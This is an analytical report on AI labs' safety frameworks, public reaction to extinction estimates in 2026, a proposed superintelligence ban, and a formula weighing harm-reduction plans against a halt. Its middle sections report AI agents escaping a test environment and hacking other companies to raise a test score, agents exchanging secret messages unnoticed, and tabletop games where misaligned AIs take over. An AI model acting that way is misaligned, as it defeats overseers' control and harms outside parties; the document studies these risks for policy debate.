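The other two leading developers adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's, though their promises to stop differ. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) compares the versions in force that year. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says only that the company might pause deployment or development if it can't reduce a danger enough. It also says that following the framework may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar rules. In the first version, Google had presented itself as acting first in the hope that others would follow.

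Google made its promises depend on what its rivals did a year before Anthropic's rewrite. It recommended that the whole industry adopt strong security for models that could automate AI research, but said it wouldn't do so alone. Anthropic's position is now close to this.

The wording of OpenAI's April 2025 framework was firmer. The company said it would pause training if a model showed "critical" abilities, such as helping experts to develop entirely new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. It could sell models in the "high" category, one step down, once it had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has reduced the risk sufficiently.

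### What the laws require

Christiano's main prediction came at least partly true. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of version 3.0 that voluntary policies such as its own helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. All three require leading developers to write and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but Williams and Freund also say that company frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. They count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted such a framework.

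Campos was also partly right. Karnofsky says that a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing is a requirement that companies have something like an RSP. But he doesn't think governments have come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under particular conditions. If he's right, a company can largely satisfy these rules by describing its own limits. That makes it easier to catch a company breaking its word, but it doesn't stop the company from choosing a high limit.

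In Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions, officials care enormously about which precautions are feasible without unduly slowing the industry, so it is much easier to require precautions that companies already take. If he is right, lawmakers base the standard they settle for mainly on company practice. A plan that persuades companies to do more could then raise the legal minimum later, while a forecast of takeover risk would have little effect on that minimum.

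Some outside reviewers wanted a firmer standard. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's original policy with British government guidance, made verifiable risk thresholds one of its top recommendations. Anthropic has since moved further from fixed requirements. In its current policy, it asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe, but acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It would like third parties with authority over all the leading developers to judge those arguments.

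It is still unclear whether the laws are a first step toward stronger ones. A reply to Campos's essay predicted that lawmakers would keep getting chances to pass AI laws as the technology became more important to the economy, so a weak early law would make a better one easier to pass. Events in July 2026 offer some support for this prediction.

### Calls to slow down in July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan,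 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary, but they didn't yet ask for a slowdown, let alone a halt. This was still a large change from February, when Anthropic complained that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction in Washington. OpenAI supported the aim as a company. It said that AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, in a statement Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

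The letter appeared in the same month as *AI 2040*, which recommends the kind of verified slowdown that such tools would make possible. The scenario may have encouraged some people to sign, but a more dramatic event also happened that month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to improve their score on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

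An accident therefore had an effect that no published threshold is known to have had at Anthropic. It also affected Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of faster AI, more visibly than any estimate of takeover risk has.

The letter asked for tools to slow development, not for a stop, so Amodei could sign it without changing his mind about an indefinite pause. It also didn't ask for a common limit on risk. Companies can still decide for themselves how much risk is too much, which Campos objected to in 2023.

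### Plans or competition?

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 cites none of the harm-reduction plans and gives no probability of takeover. This is only weak evidence that the plans didn't influence the policy, because companies seldom list everything that influenced them. *AI 2040* also came out in the same month the policy took effect, though Hobbhahn's and Greenblatt's plans were already public.

Anthropic's stated reasons are competition and the lack of regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the absence of effective rules. Anthropic also has obvious commercial reasons to keep building, which are harder for it to mention.

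Karnofsky doubts that this is even a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all of them slowed down but each gains by carrying on. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. They would have the same incentive even if Greenblatt and Hobbhahn had published nothing.

The timing also makes the plans an unlikely cause. Karnofsky began pressing for the change about a year before February 2026, well before Greenblatt published the five plans in October 2025. Hobbhahn's plan had appeared by then, but it calls for stronger security than Anthropic was willing to promise.

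Karnofsky himself may still have brought harm-reduction thinking to Anthropic. In 2023 he argued in "Success without dignity" that fairly simple measures might be enough to avoid a takeover. In 2026 he said he wanted the most risk reduction available for each unit of "business pain", and rejected the view that disaster is almost certain unless companies do dramatically better. Someone who believes this will prefer an achievable improvement to an ambitious promise that the company won't keep.

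Even so, Karnofsky's beliefs probably mattered less than the competition. Google had made its promises conditional a year earlier, and a less accommodating adviser would have faced the same rivals and the same unfinished security work. Anthropic pointed to its competitors to justify continuing. If it had wanted experts' permission, it could have pointed to Greenblatt's Plan C, which had been public for four months.

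## How did the public and politicians react to double-digit extinction estimates?

By February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, its chief executive had been quoting double-digit odds of disaster for at least eight months, with little public reaction. Seven months later, one of the company's researchers gave a lower figure in support of a colleague who had just resigned, and it alarmed politicians in two countries. The two episodes are a rough natural experiment on whether people who hear such numbers ignore them or become alarmed.

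### Amodei's 25 percent

In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that Dario Amodei put the chance of superintelligent AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent, and asked readers whether they would get on a plane with those odds of crashing. By then, at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology.

That September, an interviewer in Washington asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", researchers' slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term but answered 25 percent, and gave a 75 percent chance that things go really well. Axios' *Amodei on AI* noted that he had used the figure before. It also quoted Elon Musk, who thought AI would most likely be good but had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative because he would at least like to be alive to see it. Few company heads have come closer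 to saying that they accept the risk, though Musk did so out of curiosity rather than because of any safety plan.

Specialists had long treated such figures as ordinary data. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, gives well-known people's estimates in a plain bulleted list, from below 0.01 percent for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Holden Karnofsky, listed at 50 percent, and Paul Christiano, at 46 percent, had both promoted responsible scaling policies. The review argues that numbers this high deserve serious attention, so the plain format doesn't show indifference.

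Voters seemed fairly calm too. In a national poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 25 percent of voters expected extinction and still ranked AI below other issues. This could mean that voters had come to see the risk as normal, or that they rank issues by what they expect politicians to act on. Jain thought the danger would stay theoretical until people saw effects in their own lives, and that opinion might then change quickly.

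### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on the first stage of training new models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, added that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

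Coxon's post passed 110 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares its reach with that of two earlier resignations. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his statement drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, which drew roughly 1 million views in two days.

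The size of the number doesn't explain the difference in reaction, because Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" sounds less frightening than Amodei's 25. But Hubinger was plainer about the outcome, talking about AI killing everyone where Amodei had talked about things going badly. The comparison Axios used to make the odds vivid wasn't new either. It imagined a head of safety at Boeing announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, and its readers had already seen the plane comparison in June 2025.

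Some people were shocked mainly by how calm the reply was. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport was not much surprised that a former employee of an AI company said such things, since others had done so before. He was more shocked that Coxon's colleagues agreed. Axios explained that inside a lab a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas outsiders heard a safety alarm.

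This fits Shlegeris's account of how he came to find a 10 to 20 percent risk "chill". People who discuss the number every week stop reacting to it as a stranger would. But members of the public who heard the number didn't share that calm, and a researcher who spoke in his usual tone made them more alarmed.

The public may still get used to such figures. Most of the people who panicked in September had apparently never heard that researchers calculate the odds of extinction, so earlier warnings couldn't have dulled their reaction. NASA's managers weren't relaxed about the first damaged seal either. To see whether the public becomes numb, someone would have to measure how people react to the fifth or tenth such warning.

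### Why this warning spread

Anger about data centres is the most obvious rival explanation. Lichtenberg notes that hardly anyone was tracking opposition to data centres when Leike resigned. Public opinion in polls turned against them in February and March 2026, about when Sharma left. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity rates. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict construction.

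Anger about data centres probably made people readier to believe the worst about AI companies. But that anger was already strong in July, when AI company employees published their open letter on pacing development. Lichtenberg says neither the letter nor any of the earlier departures drew such a quick response from politicians, or one from both parties. So the anger wasn't enough on its own to cause this reaction.

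A dramatic resignation wasn't enough on its own either, since Leike, Sharma and Geoffrey Hinton had also resigned, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023, was far better known than Coxon. Coxon told Axios that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any of them vested, which helped against the charge that he was hyping the company before it sold stock to the public. But Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) describes the post as already "mega-viral" when he disclosed this. In a poll the following week, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

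Senior staff who still worked at the company publicly agreed with Coxon and put a number on the risk, which does seem new. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist urged the industry to slow down on Sunday of the same week, and on Tuesday OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. People who had just read that AI had solved a problem mathematicians couldn't may have found Coxon's forecast easier to believe.

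There may be no satisfying reason for the 110 million views. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it, so they repeat it to others, whether or not it is true. Lichtenberg adds that such cascades can start almost arbitrarily, for instance because a website's algorithm happened to promote one post and not a nearly identical earlier one. If that happened here, the views are weak evidence of what the public thinks of a 10 percent risk.

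The polls give some support to this less flattering explanation. If the episode had changed what people think of AI, survey results from before and after it should differ, but in the closest comparisons they barely do.

| What people said | Before the episode | After the episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (Economist/YouGov, May 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC, October 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |

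The May figure comes from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and the October figure from Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Two different pollsters asked that question, so the apparent fall may not reflect a change in opinion. Quinnipiac's own comparison is better, but it concerns daily life, and a person can expect AI to be useful at work and still fear extinction. The larger change came earlier, as the March figure was already up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Coxon and Hubinger seem to have drawn attention to distrust that people already felt.

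### A warning without a plan

Halt advocates object to plans, but Coxon and Hubinger gave warnings. Lifland's takeover estimates for *AI 2040*, which includes a plan, had attracted little notice two months earlier, though all were much higher than Hubinger's minimum. This fits the view that plans make a risk look ordinary. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a plan, because Lifland's estimates were also in a supplement, he doesn't work for a company building the technology, and readers could dismiss the estimates as part of a story.

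In his reply, Hubinger gave a probability and also admitted that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. Axios kept that admission in its comparison with Boeing, in which an imaginary head of safety still doesn't know how to make the aircraft safe. The admission seems likely to have frightened people at least as much as the percentage did. If Hubinger had been able to point to a detailed plan that would leave a 10 percent risk, some of his readers would probably have been less alarmed, although the danger would have been much the same.

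A plan that really reduced the risk would give people a reason to be calmer. Halt advocates worry that people would become calmer than the remaining risk justifies, and nothing that happened in September tests whether they would.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". This was a change of tone for Cruz, who had earlier argued that regulation would make America fall behind in the AI race, but the remark committed him to very little. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

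Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3 that they would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. This was five days before Coxon resigned, so they were not reacting to Coxon or Hubinger. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justifies the bill mainly by citing recent accidents in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and broke into other companies' systems, as all three companies admitted. In the OpenAI incident revealed in July, more than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement contains no estimate of the probability of extinction.

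*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence. It defines this as any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so, and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before deploying a model. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

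The pause falls somewhat short of the halt MIRI wants, because it would cover only the United States and would end when the rules were ready, whether or not anyone had shown that going further was safe. The ban on superintelligence is stricter than a halt in one respect, because it has no end date. The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence, which partly answers Leicht's fear that politicians would pass a domestic ban and put off the treaty.

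The announcement quotes the abandoned promise to pause from Anthropic's safety policy, along with similar statements from OpenAI's and Meta's policies, and says the bill would hold the companies to their word. Such promises had reassured some safety researchers, but they also gave Sanders a standard he could accuse the companies of failing to meet. A harm-reduction plan without such a promise would be less useful to him, although he could still quote its risk estimates.

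Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports Casar's complaint that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". Simeon Campos had made much the same point about Anthropic's first policy.

When Sanders and Casar published the bill on September 23, several current employees of AI companies supported it. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. The bill has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

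The reported objections have little to do with expert plans. President Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar said some people in the technology industry and elsewhere opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Leahy and Alfour had complained about safety advocates whose caution lets politicians treat a ban as extreme, and his reply is a small example. But Steinhauser had also called for a verifiable deal with China, and he may think such a deal would work better.

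### Stopping, pausing or slowing down

Support for a halt varies a great deal with the alternatives offered, as three American polls from September 2026 show. Common Dreams reported on a survey of likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a Politico poll that offered two options, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on a poll that offered four.

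| Pollster | Strongest option | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | 68% support pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence | 25% oppose it |
| Public First, for Politico | 48% would pause, since AI is "good enough" | 31% would continue |
| Quinnipiac | 30% would stop until companies' systems can be evaluated for safety | 47% would slow down |

The Data for Progress result came out the day after Coxon resigned, so the firm had probably collected most of the answers before anyone read Hubinger's reply. Even among Republicans, 63 percent supported the bill.

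Support for stopping was lowest in the Quinnipiac poll, where people could choose to slow down instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These results are consistent with crowding out, in which the option of a slowdown makes a halt less appealing, and they are the closest evidence of it in real opinion about AI. Plan A of *AI 2040* offers roughly this kind of slowdown.

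The polls weren't a controlled experiment, however, and differences in wording may have affected the answers. "Stop" sounds harsher than "pause", and telling people that AI is already good enough encourages them to agree. The option to slow down may also have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen to continue as before. In the Quinnipiac poll 77 percent wanted companies to slow down or stop, compared with the 48 percent who chose a pause in Politico's. A milder option could therefore draw some supporters away from a halt while enlarging the majority against business as usual.

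Many people also wanted a strict standard before the September panic. In a survey published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against unsafe AI, a majority thought that companies should never develop AI at the level of human experts, or should do so only after confirming that people can control it. Amodei had given his 25 percent estimate a month earlier, but few respondents are likely to have heard it.

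### How much risk would people tolerate?

None of these polls asked people for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, and no other published survey seems to have done so. The Politico poll comes closest, though only indirectly. In that poll, 63 percent of people saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity and 48 percent wanted a pause, so at least 15 percent saw that much risk but didn't choose a pause.

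Some of them may be willing to take the risk for the benefits. Others may have been undecided, or thought China would continue regardless. Because "moderate" could mean 1 percent to one person and 30 percent to another, the answer can't be compared with the figures in the plans.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. The result is what society ought to accept under certain assumptions, and a voter who hasn't agreed to those assumptions may accept far less.

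At least one politician has named a figure. William Lawrence, a Democratic House candidate in Michigan, responded to the September warnings by saying that "even a 5% chance" of a bioweapon attack, of authoritarians using AI to entrench their power or of a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too great. Five percent is lower than any risk estimate in the harm-reduction plans, and the disasters he listed are mostly less severe than a permanent takeover. Anchoring on the "more than 10 percent" he had just heard might have led him to set a higher limit. But he was campaigning, and voters were unlikely to punish him for caution.

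The plans mainly address AI takeover, but more people worry about human misuse of AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing it on their own. A risk figure that covers only takeover leaves out the danger that most respondents found more concerning.

### After the midterm elections

Politicians were still talking about extinction in early December, when Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and might escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", and compared AI with an unsafe toy or a restaurant that makes its customers ill. Curi (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* that Sanders plans to reintroduce his legislation in 2027.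 A ban on superintelligence has been gaining support among rising progressives, including Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan.

It is harder to tell whether the public stayed worried. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported at the end of October that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), which covered the December speech, still used the figure for fear of extinction from Politico's September poll.

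Her more recent evidence was that voters in November passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres, a result Sanders called "an unmistakable message" to Congress. But nobody had asked those voters about superintelligence, and someone could vote to restrict data centres just because they expected higher electricity bills.

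## How large would the effect have to be to outweigh a plan's benefit?

Publishing a harm-reduction plan could lower the overall risk of takeover even if it makes a halt a little less likely, as long as the plan helps enough in the cases where companies race anyway. Whether it lowers the risk depends on five numbers. Nobody knows any of them well, but readers can put in their own guesses and see which ones matter.

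### The break-even point

Imagine that AI development can go only two ways. Companies race on, with probability *p*, or governments coordinate on a halt or a strict slowdown. Takeover risk is *r* if companies race and *h* if governments coordinate. Before anyone publishes a plan, the total risk is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)*h*

Now someone publishes one. Racing companies follow some of its advice, which lowers the risk of a race by *d*. But some politicians who would have backed coordination decide that they needn't bother, which moves a probability *e* from coordination to racing. The total risk becomes

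(*p* + *e*)(*r* − *d*) + (1 − *p* − *e*)*h*

Subtracting the old total from the new one gives the change in risk:

−*pd* + *e*(*r* − *d* − *h*)

The *pd* is the plan's benefit, because the plan takes *d* off the risk in all the cases where companies were going to race anyway. The rest is the harm. Whenever the plan turns coordination into a race, people face a risk of *r* − *d* instead of *h*. As long as racing is still the more dangerous course, the harm and the benefit are equal when

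*e* = *pd* / (*r* − *d* − *h*)

and publishing does net harm if *e* is any larger.

A moderate case uses Greenblatt's 2025 estimates for Plans E and A, which put the risk at 75 percent in a race and 7 percent under coordination. The other two inputs are invented. They are an even chance of racing and a plan that lowers the risk in a race by 5 points. Since a race happens half the time, the plan lowers overall risk by 2.5 points. Even with the plan, a race is 63 points riskier than coordination, so each point of probability that moves from coordination to racing adds 0.63 points of risk. Publishing therefore does net harm only if it lowers the chance of coordination by more than about 4 points.

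A pessimist might put takeover risk at 95 percent in a race and 10 percent under coordination, and expect the plan to lower the risk by only 1 percentage point. The break-even value is then about 0.6 points.

The estimates in *AI 2040* give a third case. Hamamoto's guide reports the authors' odds for Plan A as 3 to 15 percent, and 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it, so 10 percent is a fair round figure for the chance of coordination. Lifland's estimates of takeover risk average about 65 percent across Plans B, C+, C and D, weighted by the midpoints of the authors' odds for those plans, compared with 28 percent for Plan A.

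| Case | *p* | *r* | *h* | *d* | Invented inputs | Break-even *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 50% | 75% | 7% | 5 points | *p* and *d* | 4 points |
| Pessimist | 50% | 95% | 10% | 1 point | all four | 0.6 points |
| *AI 2040* estimates | 90% | 65% | 28% | 5 points | *d* | 14 points |

Under the *AI 2040* estimates, publishing a plan can't do net harm. Even if the plan destroyed every chance of coordination, the total risk would still fall by about 1.3 percentage points, mostly because that chance is only 10 percent to begin with. The break-even value is proportional to *p*, so the better the prospects of a halt, the less damage a plan has to do before publishing it causes net harm. A halt advocate who thinks the politics changed in September 2026 should use a *p* much lower than 90 percent.

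### Agreeing about psychology and still disagreeing

Almost all of the difference between the moderate case and the pessimist's comes from *d*. The pessimist's break-even value would be about 3 points if the plan removed 5 points instead of 1, and the moderate's would be 0.7 if the plan removed only 1. The risk of a race, *r*, has a much smaller direct effect, but it usually explains why people disagree about *d*. Someone who puts the risk at 95 percent probably thinks alignment is far beyond present methods, in which case a plan based on those methods can't help much.

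Two people can agree about how a plan would affect politicians and still disagree about whether to publish it. Suppose both think a plan would cut the chance of coordination by 2 percentage points. Publishing it would lower the total risk by 1.2 points under the moderate inputs but raise it by 1.2 points under the pessimist's. An experiment that confirmed their shared estimate of normalization would not settle the disagreement, because it comes from the other inputs.

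In the moderate case, a plan that takes 5 points off the risk of a race does more harm than good if publishing it lowers the chance of coordination by more than about four points. It would have to prevent coordination in about one of every thirteen cases where it would otherwise have happened, which is a large effect for a document that few politicians read. But a document that takes 5 points off the risk of a race is also extraordinarily influential. For every point taken off that risk, the most coordination that can be lost before publishing does harm is about 0.8 points in the moderate case and 0.6 in the pessimist's case. Company staff do read these plans more closely than politicians do, but it would be odd to assume that a plan sways chief executives and has no effect on senators.

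Five points is probably generous, too. Lifland estimates that persuading the leading company to follow Plan C instead of Plan D is worth 15 points, so publication would need a one-in-three chance of persuading it to be worth 5. If the chance were one in thirty, *d* would be half a point, and the break-even value in the moderate case would fall to about 0.4 points. Greenblatt thinks the same switch is worth 25 points, so by his estimates a one-in-five chance would be enough for publication to be worth 5.

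Companies might also do much of what a plan recommends without reading it. In his 2023 talk, *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, Shlegeris guessed that many of the right steps would be quite obvious once very powerful AI was near. He thought nearly everyone would have thought of using AIs to help check other AIs' work, even if no alignment researcher had suggested it. If he was right, a plan that only lists such steps has a small *d*. But a company can know what to do and still not spend the money, and a published list makes that harder to hide.

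*d* could even be negative. A company might treat a short list of precautions as all it has to do, or go faster because it feels safer. Publishing the plan would then do harm even if no politician ever heard of it.

### How safe is coordination?

Planners and halt advocates also disagree about *h*, mainly because they expect a halt to last for different lengths of time. Lifland's estimates imply roughly a 60 percent chance that an international deal fails within a decade. Suppose a halt that lasts carries a 7 percent risk, and one that collapses leads back to a race that carries a 75 percent risk. The overall risk under a halt is then about 48 percent. With the other moderate inputs unchanged, a plan would have to cut the chance of a halt by more than 11 percentage points to do net harm.

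Some of Kokotajlo's tabletop exercises went this way. His group has run about 100 of them, in which people play presidents, companies and AIs. In roughly two, according to 80,000 Hours, the players agreed to restrict computing power heavily and made little progress on alignment over several years. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. The players were only guessing how governments would behave, and many of them were presumably already worried about AI, so the games are more useful as an illustration of the fear than as evidence for it.

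Halt advocates would answer that a deal with proper inspections could last much longer, and that even a failed halt gives people years they wouldn't otherwise have had. Both points lower *h*, so a halt advocate who is confident of them can keep using the 7 percent figure.

### Following a plan that nobody published

The calculation assumes that everything the plan achieves comes from publishing it. But Greenblatt or Hobbhahn could brief companies privately, and the companies could take the same precautions without any politician hearing that experts had a plan. If private briefings achieved 4 of the 5 points in the moderate case, publication would add 1, and the break-even value would drop from 4 points to 0.8.

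This seems to me the best practical suggestion a halt advocate could take from the formula, except that secrecy has costs of its own.

Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a plan they haven't seen, or notice when a company ignores it. Private advice reaches only the companies whose staff the researchers know. And if a secret plan that accepted a 20 percent risk of takeover leaked, it would look far worse than a published one. *AI 2040* couldn't work privately, because it depends on persuading governments.

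### Plans that make coordination more likely

So far *e* has been a loss, but a plan can also make coordination more likely and racing less likely. In that case, publishing the plan lowers the total risk even if companies ignore all its technical advice.

*AI 2040* was meant to do this, since it argues for a deal with China, and Soares hopes that it might even lead to a shutdown. Its authors continued in that direction in August 2026, when they proposed several options for American regulation, including a temporary pause on improving the leading models and a maximum level of risk that outside assessors would enforce. Hamamoto reports that on September 30 Kokotajlo urged a Senate subcommittee to redirect computing power away from automating AI research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading companies use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and argued that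 cutting this to about 10 percent would slow the race significantly. He was already famous for *AI 2027*, so the Senate might well have invited him without *AI 2040*.

A plan that compares several futures can also make a halt look better. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Barnett and Scher's report shows that a halt depends on fewer conditions than the other strategies and can succeed in more than one way. Readers can't make that comparison from a plan that covers only careful racing.

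Racing and coordination are also connected. In many of the tabletop exercises, leaders raced until something frightening happened, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and then agreed to shut everything down, usually too late. A plan that helps companies catch a misbehaving AI earlier might lead to that agreement sooner. It might also prevent the small accident that would have scared everyone into agreeing. Evidence of danger doesn't always lead to a pause, though. In one game, the AIs at several companies recommended one, and the people playing the chief executives told them to go faster.

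### Ten plans instead of one

Plans that each pass the test could fail it together. Suppose ten groups publish plans, and each plan lowers the chance of coordination by 1 point. With the moderate inputs, each would be well under the 4-point limit. But the plans mostly recommend the same things, such as better security and closer monitoring, so together they might lower the takeover risk in a race by only 5 points. They would also lower the chance of coordination by 10 points, and the total risk would rise by 3.8 points.

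The harm might level off too. Once a senator believes that experts have a plan for carrying on, an eleventh plan probably won't make her believe it much more. Later plans can also correct earlier ones. An author needs to estimate how much one more plan would add to those already in print, and a plan that repeats Hobbhahn's list probably adds almost no benefit.

### Refusing to do the sum

Some people would reject this whole way of deciding because they think nobody may expose everyone on Earth to a serious chance of death without their consent. In their view, a company that does so wrongs those people even if a rival would have been more reckless. A drunk driver can't excuse himself by saying that a drunker friend would otherwise have driven. By this reasoning, a harm-reduction plan is advice on how to commit a wrong more carefully, and whoever writes it shares some of the blame. The formula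 also treats racing as a matter of chance, although the companies could choose to stop.

AI companies give them good reason to be suspicious, because some people there justify their work with a similar calculation. Fortune (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Their theory was that no rival would act as responsibly. In the terms used above, they think that *p* is high whatever they do and that having Anthropic in front lowers *r*. Every company can believe this about itself, and each has a large financial stake in the answer. If they all act on it, they create the race that each assumed would happen anyway.

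The planners reply that they aren't building the technology. A nurse can hand out clean needles without approving of heroin, and a researcher can believe that no company may impose a 10 percent risk of takeover and still tell companies how to reduce it to 5 percent. Shlegeris took this position in 2023, when he wrote that his plan made sense only in "exceptionally dire circumstances". A researcher who withholds a plan also bears some responsibility if companies race anyway and the plan would have prevented a takeover.

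A strict limit on risk also doesn't settle whether to publish a plan. Someone who would allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of takeover must reject both coordination, with a 7 percent risk, and racing, with a 75 percent risk. They could fairly say that the remaining risk under a halt comes from those who violate it, so the governments enforcing the halt aren't imposing that risk on anyone. That helps assign blame for a takeover, but a researcher with a finished plan still has to decide whether to publish it.

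The planners' reply works less well for *AI 2040*, because governments could still choose a halt instead of Plan A. *AI 2040* therefore has to argue that a halt would be more dangerous, which brings back the dispute about *h*. It could add that governments acting by treaty have more right to take such a risk than a company does, but people in countries that never signed the treaty would face the same risk.
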